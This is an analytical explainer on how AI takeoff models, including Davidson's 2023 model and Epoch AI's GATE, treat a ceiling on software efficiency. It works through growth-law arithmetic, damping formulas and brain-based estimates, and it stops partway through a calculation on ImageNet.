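# Software efficiency ceilings in AI takeoff models: Davidson's 2023 model, GATE and the AI 2027 forecasts

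## What is a software efficiency ceiling, and how can one tell whether it matters?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. Researchers build simulations to estimate how long that period might last. Many of these treat AI capability as the product of how much computation developers have and how well their software uses it. The supply of chips and electricity limits the amount of computation. A software efficiency ceiling is an assumed limit on how much developers can get out of each unit of computation, however much research they do.

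Four models published between 2023 and 2025 handle this limit in different ways. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, simulates the economy and AI research together to estimate how many years would pass between the point when AI could easily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could take over all of them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a similar account of AI development with a standard economic model of saving, investment and growth. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast, from April 2025, uses a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software research goes with AI help than with humans alone. The AI Futures Model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), replaced that forecast.

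### Effective compute

Developers train an AI system by running arithmetic operations that adjust it to data. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better software, which includes both algorithms and training data, lets developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Software efficiency measures this saving as a multiple of the efficiency of a baseline year's algorithms, which is set to 1. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency.

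Suppose a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run in the baseline year, and some years later software efficiency has risen from 1 to 10. The same 10²⁵ FLOP now do what 10²⁶ would have done with the old methods, so effective compute has grown by one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives a similar example, in which one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. If software efficiency has a ceiling of 10,000, those 10²⁵ FLOP can never be worth more than 10²⁹ FLOP with the old methods. With efficiency already at 10, three OOMs of headroom remain.

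A ceiling means little without its baseline year. Davidson measures efficiency relative to 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI's documentation for GATE uses a 2025 baseline, so the same limit would be a larger number in Davidson's units.

How soon developers might use up a given amount of headroom depends on how fast software efficiency grows, which nobody knows well. A best guess published in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Four orders of magnitude of headroom would last four years at tenfold annual growth and about thirteen years at twofold.

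The same newsletter essay gives reasons to be wary of treating efficiency as a single number. One is that the gain from a new design can depend on the size of the training run. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Another is that part of measured progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does not let the same compute reach a capability beyond that of the large model, so it is poor evidence about how far the frontier can move. *GATE* lists among its limitations that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension, and a ceiling on software efficiency has the same problem.

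### The growth law

Davidson's model and GATE both turn research into software efficiency with what economists call a semi-endogenous growth law. "Endogenous" means that progress comes from research inside the model, and "semi" that steady progress needs research to keep growing. The economist Charles Jones proposed the law in 1995 to explain productivity in whole economies. For software it reads:

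growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−φ)

S is software efficiency, R is research input, and θ is a constant that modellers set so that the equation matches the growth observed so far.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra research raises the growth rate at a given moment. Doubling the research input doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to research efforts crowding each other out, since two teams often pursue the same idea.

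The exponent φ (phi) determines how past efficiency gains affect future ones. If φ is positive, improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises, which is called the fishing-out effect. If φ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a fixed research effort can sustain. If φ were negative, old discoveries would make new ones easier.

The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to software R&D. If research input grows at a steady rate g, the extra research raises the growth rate of efficiency in proportion to λ × g, while fishing out lowers it in proportion to φ times the current growth rate of efficiency. The two effects balance when efficiency grows at (λ/φ) × g. Cumulative research also ends up growing at rate g, so efficiency doubles λ/φ times each time cumulative research doubles. Davidson estimated for Open Philanthropy that software doubles 1.25 times for each doubling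 of cumulative research spending. If spending grows at 25% a year, software efficiency then grows at about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

Once AI does the research, software progress speeds up if the ratio λ/φ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes the simplest case, in which the chip stock stays fixed and research input (R) is proportional to software efficiency (S). Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−φ). If λ is larger than φ, each gain in efficiency speeds up the next, and the equation has S reaching infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as S rises.

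The available estimates of returns fall on both sides of 1. For the chess program Stockfish, where the data are best, Epoch AI found returns of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and solvers for logic problems all exceeded 1, but each rests on a single data point for output, and none is statistically significantly different from 1. The simple case also leaves out experiments. If researchers need large amounts of compute to test ideas, and better software does little to reduce that need, the equation overstates the feedback.

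### Why a ceiling is a separate assumption

It is easy to take fishing out for a ceiling, since both make progress harder. But the growth law has no maximum in it. Hold research constant, set λ and φ to 1, and choose θ so that efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year. Efficiency then rises by one unit each year. By the time it reaches 10 the growth rate is 10%, and at 100 it is 1%. Growth keeps getting slower, yet efficiency eventually passes any number one cares to name. The same holds for every positive φ. With constant research, the solution is

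S(t) = (S₀^φ + φθR^λ × t)^(1/φ)

where S₀ is the starting efficiency and t is time, and this expression increases forever.

The lack of a maximum becomes obvious when returns are above 1 and research is automated. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* observes that in simplified models of this kind "progress goes to infinity", and calls that implausible. A modeller who agrees has to add a limit explicitly.

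There are decent grounds for believing that some limit exists. *GATE* points to computer science, where a good share of standard algorithms already have running times that match a proven lower bound. For example, any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons, and common methods already achieve that. This evidence is indirect, because such bounds describe how running time grows with the size of the problem, which leaves room for constant-factor savings. They also apply to exactly specified problems, and nobody has proven one for training a system that can do a scientist's job.

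A cruder argument, which applies directly to training, is that every task takes some computation. Davidson's median AGI training requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If software became 10³⁶ times as efficient as it was in 2020, a developer could train such a system with one operation. On those assumptions, the limit for this task must be less than 36 OOMs above the 2020 level, and surely far less. Both arguments support including a ceiling in the model, but they leave its value almost entirely open.

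### Hard caps and gradual damping

A modeller who includes a ceiling must also decide how software efficiency grows below it. Under a hard cap, efficiency follows the growth law unchanged until it reaches the maximum, then stops growing. With gradual damping, the model multiplies the growth rate by a damping factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks as efficiency approaches the ceiling.

The choice matters more than one might expect. The table below shows a hypothetical case where research would raise efficiency by one OOM a year without a limit, and the ceiling is four OOMs above the starting level. As in GATE, the damping factor is the share of the original headroom that remains.

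| Years from start | Gain with no cap (OOMs) | Gain with a hard cap (OOMs) | Gain with gradual damping (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 3.9 |

Under the hard cap, growth in the first four years is the same as it would be without a limit. Damping slows growth from the start, and efficiency approaches the ceiling without reaching it. A model that includes both damping and fishing out slows software progress for two different reasons. In a review of GATE, Ryan Greenblatt listed how returns to software research fall near the limits among the "thorniest and most important questions" about takeoff, and he found it unclear how the model handled this.

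Hardware limits can look similar to a software ceiling but should be distinguished from it. *GATE* also limits physical compute to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, because the Earth has to shed the heat that chips give off. This limit reduces the amount of usable compute without changing its growth law. For example, a chip stock with a nominal capacity equal to the limit delivers half that capacity. When effective compute levels off in a simulation, either the hardware limit or the software ceiling could be the cause.

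### When a ceiling binds

Economists say that a constraint "binds" when it changes the outcome. A software ceiling can bind in three senses: the simulation may reach it, it may noticeably slow growth, or it may change the model's main result, which in Davidson's model is the number of years from 20% to 100% automation. A ceiling can bind in one of these senses without binding in the others.

In the imaginary case, whether the simulation reaches the ceiling doesn't show whether the ceiling affects the date of full automation. Suppose full automation requires a gain of two OOMs. With the hard cap, software makes that gain in year two, exactly as it would with no cap, and reaches the ceiling in year four, too late to change the date. With damping, software never reaches the ceiling, but the two-OOM gain takes 2.8 years instead of two.

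Each sense therefore needs its own test.

- **Reached.** Compare the highest software efficiency in the simulation with the ceiling, and give the date. Under damping the two never quite meet, so the test needs a stated margin, such as a tenth of an OOM.
- **Slows growth.** Read off the damping factor along the trajectory. A value of 0.9 means that the ceiling is taking away a tenth of the growth that the law would otherwise give at that level of efficiency and research. In the imaginary case the factor drops below 0.9 within the first six months. A falling growth rate proves nothing by itself, because fishing out produces one too.
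- **Changes the headline result.** Run the model again with the ceiling an OOM higher, an OOM lower and, if the software permits, removed, and leave every other setting alone. If the headline result barely moves, the ceiling does not bind in this sense, even if the simulation reaches it.

Testing whether the ceiling matters in GATE takes more than one rerun with one new ceiling. The model's imaginary planner considers the whole future when choosing investment, so a lower ceiling can change spending on software research years before efficiency gets near it. The numerical solver can also go wrong. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the GATE playground, the model's online version, that some parameter ranges give unreliable predictions, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

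If rerunning the model is impractical, simple arithmetic gives a first indication of whether the ceiling matters. If training requires 10³⁶ effective FLOP, as Davidson assumes, and developers can afford a run of 10³⁰ physical FLOP, software has to supply the other six OOMs through improvements over 2020 algorithms. A hard cap at twelve OOMs would then not change the date of full automation, but a cap at five would mean developers needed ten times as much physical compute. The arithmetic is less reliable if growth slows gradually as software approaches the ceiling, because a ceiling at twelve OOMs would already have halved the growth rate by the time software had gained six.

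## What ceiling did Davidson's 2023 model set, and did its simulations reach it?

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, each order of magnitude (OOM) of software progress lowers the returns to further research, until progress reaches a ceiling where more research achieves nothing. The height of that ceiling is harder to establish. The appendix on it in *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the published summary, explains the mechanism but gives no figure for software, and refers readers to a tab of the model's online playground. A figure of 12 OOMs above 2020 algorithms comes from Epoch AI's later paper on GATE, which traces it to an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs.

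If the 12-OOM ceiling is right, software in a typical simulation is about halfway to it when AI becomes able to do all cognitive tasks. By then the ceiling has cut the returns to research by nearly half, although the date of full automation probably depends more on other assumptions. After that, the ceiling matters much more, because it helps determine whether AI can keep improving its own software without more or better chips.

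### What drives software in the model

In the model, physical compute is the number of FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars spent on the largest training run. As effective compute in that run grows, AI can do more tasks. Training AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks requires about four orders of magnitude less effective compute than the 10³⁶ FLOP required for AGI, though Davidson considers any gap from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

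Davidson based the AGI training requirement on Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which used comparisons with biological systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the economy. Cotra's median estimate was 10³⁵ FLOP, and Davidson multiplied this by ten because AGI is plausibly harder. GATE derives its requirement by the same method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

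Davidson's estimate of 1.25 for the returns to software research comes from a few rough numbers. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 52% a year. Tamay Besiroglu's authorship data suggested that research effort in computer vision was growing at about 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 2.5. Davidson then halved this figure, partly because researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and would probably make slower progress on something nobody has yet built. The Monte Carlo analysis, which reruns the model many times with randomly drawn parameters, allows returns from 0.8 to 5.

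Humans do nearly all the research at first, and AI gradually takes over. The report gives a simplified equation for this:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AIs doing software research, and f is the share of research tasks that AI performs. As f rises from 0 to 1, research goes from depending only on humans to depending only on AIs. If AI does a quarter of the tasks and effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds 25 percentage points to the growth of research, which is as much as Davidson expects from rising human investment. Better software raises f by making the largest training run more capable, so AI can take over more tasks, and it raises C by letting developers run more AIs on the same chips.

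In a simple version of the model with human investment alone, effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, so it crosses the four-OOM gap and completes takeoff in eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully and adding some bottlenecks lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. Davidson's best-guess run also lets AI automate research and the economy, which shortens takeoff to about five years.

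The 10,000 Monte Carlo runs have a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. Epoch AI, which coded the model and ran the simulations, gives a median of 3.6 years in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Davidson gives two reasons why the median is shorter than the best-guess run, neither of which involves the ceiling. Low AGI requirements rule out large gaps, which brings the median down to about four years, and research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which brings it down to about three.

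### How the ceiling enters the equations

In Bio Anchors, software doubled every two to three years until it hit a maximum. Davidson instead made the returns to research shrink by a constant amount for each OOM of progress. If returns start at r₀ and there are H OOMs of headroom, then once software efficiency has risen from 1 to S, returns are

r = r₀ × (1 − log₁₀S / H)

The expression in brackets is the damping factor. In the report's hardware example, returns start at 2 and the limit is six OOMs away, so returns fall to 1 after three OOMs of progress. The report uses the same model for software.

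The ceiling thus works by making the fishing-out effect steeper. Far below the limit, a doubling of cumulative research yields about 1.25 doublings of software, and close to the limit it yields almost none. Following the rule through from the start gives

log₁₀S = H × (1 − e^(−r₀q/H))

where q is the number of OOMs by which cumulative research has grown. For small q this is close to r₀ × q, the result with no ceiling at all. For large q it levels off at H.

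The table applies these formulas to a software gain of five OOMs over 2020, with returns starting at 1.25.

| Ceiling above 2020 level (OOMs) | Returns after a five-OOM gain | Growth in cumulative research for that gain (OOMs) | Gain at which returns fall to 1 (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.21 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| None | 1.25 | 4.0 | Never |

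Setting the ceiling too high causes a larger error than setting it too low. If the true limit is 15 OOMs and a modeller assumes 12, the model overestimates the research needed for the five-OOM gain by a factor of about two. If the true limit is only six, the model underestimates it by a factor of more than 2,000.

The last column matters because software research by AI can speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips only while returns are above 1. If returns start at 1.25, they fall to 1 once software has used a fifth of its headroom, whatever the size of that headroom. Under a 12-OOM ceiling, this happens after 2.4 OOMs, well short of the limit.

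Davidson gives another reason for letting returns decline. Research across the economy yields only about a third of a doubling of output for each doubling of effort, and one would expect an unusually productive field to move back towards that average. With a 12-OOM ceiling, software returns would drop to a third after 8.8 OOMs. Raising the ceiling in the playground therefore also slows the decline in returns.

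For hardware, Davidson reports that introducing a limit makes no significant difference to the results as long as it is at least 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar. At the rental price he quotes, about a dollar an hour for an Nvidia A100 chip, a dollar bought roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁵ is more than seven OOMs higher. This doesn't show that a 12-OOM software ceiling also has little effect, because hardware returns start at 5.2 and can fall a long way before they reach 1, while software returns start just above 1.

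### Does the human brain justify 12 OOMs?

A comparison with the human brain puts the software ceiling at the point where developers can train AGI with no more computation than a person's brain performs in growing up and learning a profession. Davidson's report cites 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as a standard median estimate of the brain's computation. Thirty years last about a billion seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty. Cotra used this human-lifetime figure as one of the anchors in Bio Anchors. It is 12 orders of magnitude below Davidson's AGI training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP.

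Davidson's appendix refers to "physical limits" and doesn't mention the brain, so it doesn't confirm that the ceiling came from this. The GATE paper adopts the same anchor, and its explanation is still plausible because Davidson's report uses brain comparisons elsewhere, for the compute needed to run AGI and for the size of the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks.

The brain is an odd basis for a physical limit, though. If the estimate of its computation is right, it shows that human-level learning is possible with about 10²⁴ FLOP, but not that this is the minimum. One reviewer of Davidson's work, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, would not be surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% of its cortical synapses, perhaps because they have less noise, perform sequential steps faster, or learn by a better method. If computation fell in proportion, the lifetime figure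 would drop to 10²² FLOP and the ceiling would rise to 14 OOMs.

The figure of 12 OOMs may also be too high, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime figure leaves out that evolutionary search. Developers could match the lifetime figure only if they found a comparable head start and built it into their algorithms.

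Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 methods is no more certain. Much of the uncertainty comes from the horizon length, which is roughly how much data a model has to process before one can tell whether a change has improved it. For a model of the same size, going from a horizon of one second to one year multiplies the training compute by about 30 million, or 7.5 OOMs. So a large part of the 12 OOMs may reflect an assumption about how slowly AI would learn long tasks with 2020 methods. If that assumption is too pessimistic, AGI needs less compute, and the gap between that requirement and the brain is smaller.

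That creates a problem for any simulation that varies the AGI requirement but keeps the ceiling fixed. With a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, the brain anchor allows only six OOMs of software improvement. If the ceiling stayed at 12, developers could eventually train AGI with 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of what the brain is assumed to use. A modeller who uses the brain as an anchor therefore has to adjust the ceiling whenever the requirement changes.

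Davidson's central estimate is that running an AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, only two OOMs more than the brain. If the brain is also the limit for running AI, software could reduce that requirement by only about two OOMs. Davidson acknowledges that software could improve training and running at different rates, but mostly treats the two as one. If both improved by 12 OOMs, a computer performing 100,000 operations a second could run an AGI, at a ten-billionth of the brain's estimated speed. The limit on running AI matters because once AI does the research, the amount of research depends on how many AIs developers can run.

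A ceiling stated as a fixed multiple also ignores the size of the training run, even though the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with run size. In the data the reviewer cites, that advantage would be about 150 times larger for a run of 10³⁶ FLOP than for one of 10²⁴ FLOP. Three such advances would together add a factor of several million, or more than six OOMs. If software gains work this way, a limit of 12 OOMs for small runs would not apply to runs large enough to produce AGI.

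### Does the ceiling affect the path to AGI?

Davidson's published medians allow a rough estimate of how much software efficiency improves by the time of full automation. Five years before full automation, efficiency doubles every 2.4 years, and one year before, it doubles every 0.2 years. If the growth rate rises by the same factor each year in between, efficiency doubles about seven times in those four years. It doubles another five times in the final year even if growth stops accelerating. These twelve doublings amount to nearly four OOMs. Research at the human-led pace adds about two more between 2020 and the start of the five-year period, assuming that AGI arrives in 2043, the median year that Open Philanthropy published. That puts software efficiency five to six OOMs above its 2020 level by full automation.

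An estimate from compute gives a similar answer. Davidson's report puts the world's stock of discrete GPUs at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year and assumes that a single training run could use at most a tenth of the world's computation, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If more and better chips multiply this by between 1,000 and 10,000 over two decades, software has to supply the remaining 4.7 to 5.7 OOMs to reach 10³⁶. Both estimates are crude, because the medians for different years need not describe any single simulation run and the growth in chips is only an illustration.

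With a ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), software is still at least six OOMs below the limit when AI can do every cognitive task. But the ceiling does slow software progress. The damping factor is about 0.8 when takeoff begins and between 0.5 and 0.6 when it ends, by which time returns to software research have fallen from 1.25 to about 0.7. Progress still accelerates because AI takes over more of the research and developers add chips.

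It is harder to say whether this changes the headline result, because none of Davidson's headline results isolates the software ceiling. The closest evidence is a ranking of parameters by how much they affect the results, and no ceiling appears in the top seven. That suggests the ceiling is not among the main influences, but the ranking doesn't show how large the ceiling's effect is. As the reviewer points out, the analysis varies one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their defaults. It could easily miss a ceiling that matters only when AGI is hard to train.

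The model's sensitivity to returns gives a better indication of the ceiling's effect, because the ceiling acts only through returns. Davidson reports that starting with returns of 2.5 instead of 1.25 would bring AGI forward by about three years and speed up takeoff. A 12-OOM ceiling lowers returns by a similar proportion, but gradually, with its full effect only at the end, so it probably delays AGI by a few years at most.

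In the simple eight-year calculation of takeoff length, software contributes about 0.13 OOM of the half OOM gained each year. If the ceiling removed between a fifth and a half of that contribution, takeoff would last between 8.5 and 9.2 years. This calculation leaves out automation, which makes software's contribution larger. To raise software from two OOMs above its 2020 level to 5.7, cumulative research has to grow about 30 times more with a 12-OOM ceiling than without one. AI researchers would make up that difference in under a year at the pace the model reaches a year before full automation, but it would take more than a decade at the human-led pace. The actual delay depends on how early automation gets going, and only a rerun of the whole model with a different ceiling would settle how long it is.

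The published Monte Carlo figures for takeoff speed include only runs in which full automation happens by 2100, which may hide part of the ceiling's effect. A low ceiling combined with a high AGI requirement could prevent full automation, and such a run would be excluded from the figures instead of lengthening the median takeoff.

### What happens after AGI

Davidson's best guess is that it would take less than a year to go from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at practically all cognitive tasks. The main reason is that AGI would increase research effort on software more than tenfold. Davidson estimates that software efficiency is already doubling about once a year, so if ten times the effort meant ten times the speed, it would double ten times in a year, a gain of three orders of magnitude.

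The full report works through an example of the first doubling. Suppose doubling software efficiency now takes 40,000 years of human research, and will take a hundred times as much, or four million years, by the time AGI arrives. A developer has trained AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months and assigns a tenth of that computing power to software research. If each AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the developer can run about 100 million of them. They would finish the work in about two weeks, though Davidson allows about a month.

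After that, software progress would accelerate itself only if returns were still above 1. Davidson calls this a software singularity and expects that it could improve software by many orders of magnitude and bring it close to its physical limits within months. Returns would worsen along the way, so growth would eventually slow and depend on new chips.

The ceiling determines when that happens, which may be before AGI under the central estimates. The table below shows a hypothetical case in which software is five OOMs above its 2020 level when AGI arrives, the first doubling would take a month at the initial rate, and the number and quality of chips stay fixed.

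| Returns in 2020 | Ceiling above 2020 level | Time to gain one OOM | Two OOMs | Three OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | None | 2.7 months | 4.3 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.25 | 12 OOMs | 6 months | 3.3 years | 38 years |
| 2.5 | None | 1.8 months | 2.3 months | 2.4 months |
| 2.5 | 12 OOMs | 2.6 months | 4.6 months | 6.8 months |

When returns start at 1.25, a ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) limits the software explosion to a rapid gain of one or two OOMs, even though software is still seven OOMs below the ceiling when AGI arrives. If returns instead start at 2.5, Davidson's estimate before he halved it, software still gains three OOMs in about seven months. A gain of several OOMs soon after AGI therefore requires returns above the central estimate, a higher ceiling, or a growing supply of compute.

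In the full model, the supply does grow, because AI also speeds up chip design and economic growth. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later rerun of the model by another researcher, raised the growth rates of compute and software to match newer data from Epoch AI. It also lowered the AGI requirement to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, assuming that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In its central scenario, software efficiency rises by six to seven OOMs in the two years around full automation, while hardware efficiency rises by about four. About three-quarters of the growth in AI capabilities over those two years comes after full automation.

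In that run, software gets much closer to a 12-OOM ceiling than it does before AGI in Davidson's version. If software improved threefold a year from 2020 until the jump begins in 2028, it would already have gained almost four OOMs, and the jump would bring the total to ten or more. With an AGI requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, the human-lifetime figure is only 8.3 OOMs lower, so a ten-OOM gain would overshoot this brain anchor and let developers train AGI with about a fiftieth of the computation the brain is assumed to use. The rerun mainly changes growth rates and current automation, and neither change adjusts the ceiling to fit the lower requirement.

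Davidson's 2023 work focused on the period before AGI, which may be why it says so little about how high the ceiling is. A 2025 follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, makes the distance to software's limits one of its main subjects.

### Experiments and other brakes on software

Software progress can slow in the model for reasons other than the ceiling. Tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest of the research, and these bottlenecks slow progress more in the full simulation than in the simplified equation above. Researchers also duplicate more of each other's work when a field grows quickly. In Davidson's equations, this duplication mostly lengthens the delay between an increase in research and the resulting progress, because the historical data already reflect the usual amount of it.

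The most important factor that could slow software progress is compute for experiments, which the simple growth equation leaves out. Davidson's report is inconsistent about whether the full model accounts for it. Davidson writes in one place that a constant share of software research tasks depends on physical compute, which better algorithms can't increase, but cautions in a footnote elsewhere that the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from computational experiments.

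Accounting for experiments in software research could matter as much as the ceiling. For hardware research, the report assumes that physical equipment accounts for 30% of the work, and multiplies returns by the remaining 70% to test whether progress can feed on itself. This lowers hardware returns from 5.2 to 3.6, still well above the threshold of 1. If the same rule applied to software, experiments would only have to account for a fifth of the work to lower returns from 1.25 to the threshold. With that share and a 12-OOM ceiling, returns at AGI would fall from about 0.7 to less than 0.6.

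Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* disputes that experiments would hold software back this much. It argues that researchers can probably substitute thinking for compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest, and that there is a good chance the compute bottleneck slows a software explosion only in its late stages. If so, the bottleneck would begin to matter just as the ceiling was also reducing returns, and it would be hard to tell from a simulated trajectory which of the two was slowing progress.

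The model also assumes that a better algorithm can immediately improve every AI already running. This leaves out delays in putting new software to use, which would further slow growth. The reviewer objected that growth can accelerate without limit only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. If retraining or testing a new system always took at least a month, software could not keep doubling every two weeks through a chain of improvements that each depended on the last, however high the ceiling was.

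## What ceiling does GATE set, and how good are its reasons?

By default, GATE allows AI software to become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was at the start of 2025, a gain of four orders of magnitude (OOMs). Epoch AI offers three arguments about how high the ceiling should be. A calculation about image recognition suggests about ten OOMs, and a comparison with the human brain suggests twelve. The default is based on the third argument, an extrapolation of past progress, which suggests that software will probably gain another four.

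None of the three reasons gives good support for a ceiling of four OOMs. The image calculation contains an error. Correcting it happens to bring the result down to about four OOMs, but changing the other assumptions moves it by several OOMs. The extrapolation is a reason to expect at least four OOMs of progress, but it doesn't support a limit of four.

### How GATE works

In GATE, an imaginary planner runs the world economy from 2025 onwards, dividing its output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner aims to maximise the utility that a typical household gets from consumption over all future years, discounted by default at 5% a year. Spending on AI lowers consumption now and raises it later, once AI takes over work and output grows.

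The planner also divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training compute adds to a single continuous training run. As the run grows, AI can do more of the economy's tasks, from 10% at the start to all of them at about 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do.

In GATE, a better algorithm improves every chip that developers already own, while a better chip design improves only the chips they buy afterwards. A low software ceiling therefore limits the only investment that can upgrade all existing chips at once. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called this distinction between software and hardware research critical and thought the model's attention to limits was equally important.

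### The damping factor

GATE multiplies the growth rate from the semi-endogenous growth law by this damping factor:

damping factor = (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S(0))

S_max is the ceiling, and S(0) is the efficiency at the start of 2025, which equals 1 by definition. The factor falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling, and each OOM of progress lowers it by the same amount. Davidson used the same expression to reduce the returns to cumulative research.

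| Ceiling | Factor after a one-OOM gain | Two OOMs | Three OOMs | Four OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 10⁴ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10⁵ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10⁸ | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10¹² | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The logarithms in this formula make growth slow much earlier than on a logistic curve, which also levels off at a maximum but uses the factor 1 − S/S_max. With a ceiling of 10,000, a logistic curve still has 90% of its full growth rate when efficiency reaches 1,000, while GATE's curve, known as a Gompertz curve, has 25%. Golub suggested testing how the conclusions would change if apparently exponential trends were "logistic curves masquerading as exponential". GATE's curve already levels off, but Epoch AI presents it as a flexible way to represent different beliefs about limits and cites no evidence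 that software progress slows in this particular way.

Whether damping or fishing out slows software progress more depends on the exponent φ, for which Epoch AI has published two incompatible values. The GATE paper sets φ to 0.32. Epoch AI's later documentation lists returns of 1.25 and a λ of 0.14, which together imply a φ of about 0.11. After a two-OOM gain, with research spending unchanged, fishing out cuts the growth rate by 77% if φ is 0.32 and by 40% if it is 0.11. Damping halves the growth rate in either case, so under the later settings the ceiling slows software progress more than fishing out does.

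The planner can't easily recover the lost growth by spending more on research. With λ at 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only 10%. Offsetting a damping factor of 0.5 would take about 140 times as much spending.

### The default and the range

The GATE paper gives two defaults for the ceiling: 10⁴ in its table of parameters and 10⁵ in the explanation that follows. This looks like a drafting error, since the table and the explanation also disagree on λ. The table lists a default of 0.0625, which is outside its own stated range of 0.14 to 1, while the explanation uses 0.14. Epoch AI's later documentation confirms 10⁴ as the default ceiling and gives four orders of magnitude as its central estimate.

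Epoch AI also widened the range of values it considers plausible. The paper's range is 50 to 10⁸, which excludes the results of two of its own three arguments. The documentation's range is 100 to 10¹², with two OOMs as a "loose lower bound" and the brain comparison as a rough upper end. The default did not change, so in OOMs it went from slightly below the middle of the range to a fifth of the way up.

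Epoch AI calls the software ceiling "highly speculative" and its own arguments for it very rough. The hardware ceiling has a firmer basis because each step in its derivation describes something engineers can measure, and software has no comparable physical quantity. Epoch AI took a physical estimate of how many operations a conventional chip could ever perform per joule, multiplied it by the energy a dollar might buy, and spread the result over ten years of use. Even so, the hardware estimate is uncertain by about two OOMs in each direction.

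### The ImageNet calculation

In its first argument, Epoch AI estimates the least computation that could train an image classifier and compares it with the computation used to train a real one. The estimate relies on a theorem about the size of neural networks. A network can usually fit n training examples with about n parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that fitting the examples smoothly takes many more.

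A smooth function is one whose output changes only a little when its input changes a little. Its Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Suppose each of the n examples consists of d numbers and its label contains some random noise. If a network with p parameters fits the data more closely than the noise should allow, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, L must be at least

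√(nd/p)

Keeping L close to 1 therefore takes about n × d parameters.

The proof works by counting functions. If the data satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, meaning they are suitably spread out, any single function has a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²) of fitting n random labels. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. Unless p is at least about nd/L², it is very unlikely that any of them fits.

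Epoch AI applies this result to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It sets n to 1,000, the number of categories in ImageNet, and d to 40. The value of d comes from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), which estimates that between 26 and 43 numbers are enough to describe how ImageNet photographs vary. Each photograph contains 150,528 pixel values. Multiplying n by d gives a network with 40,000 parameters.

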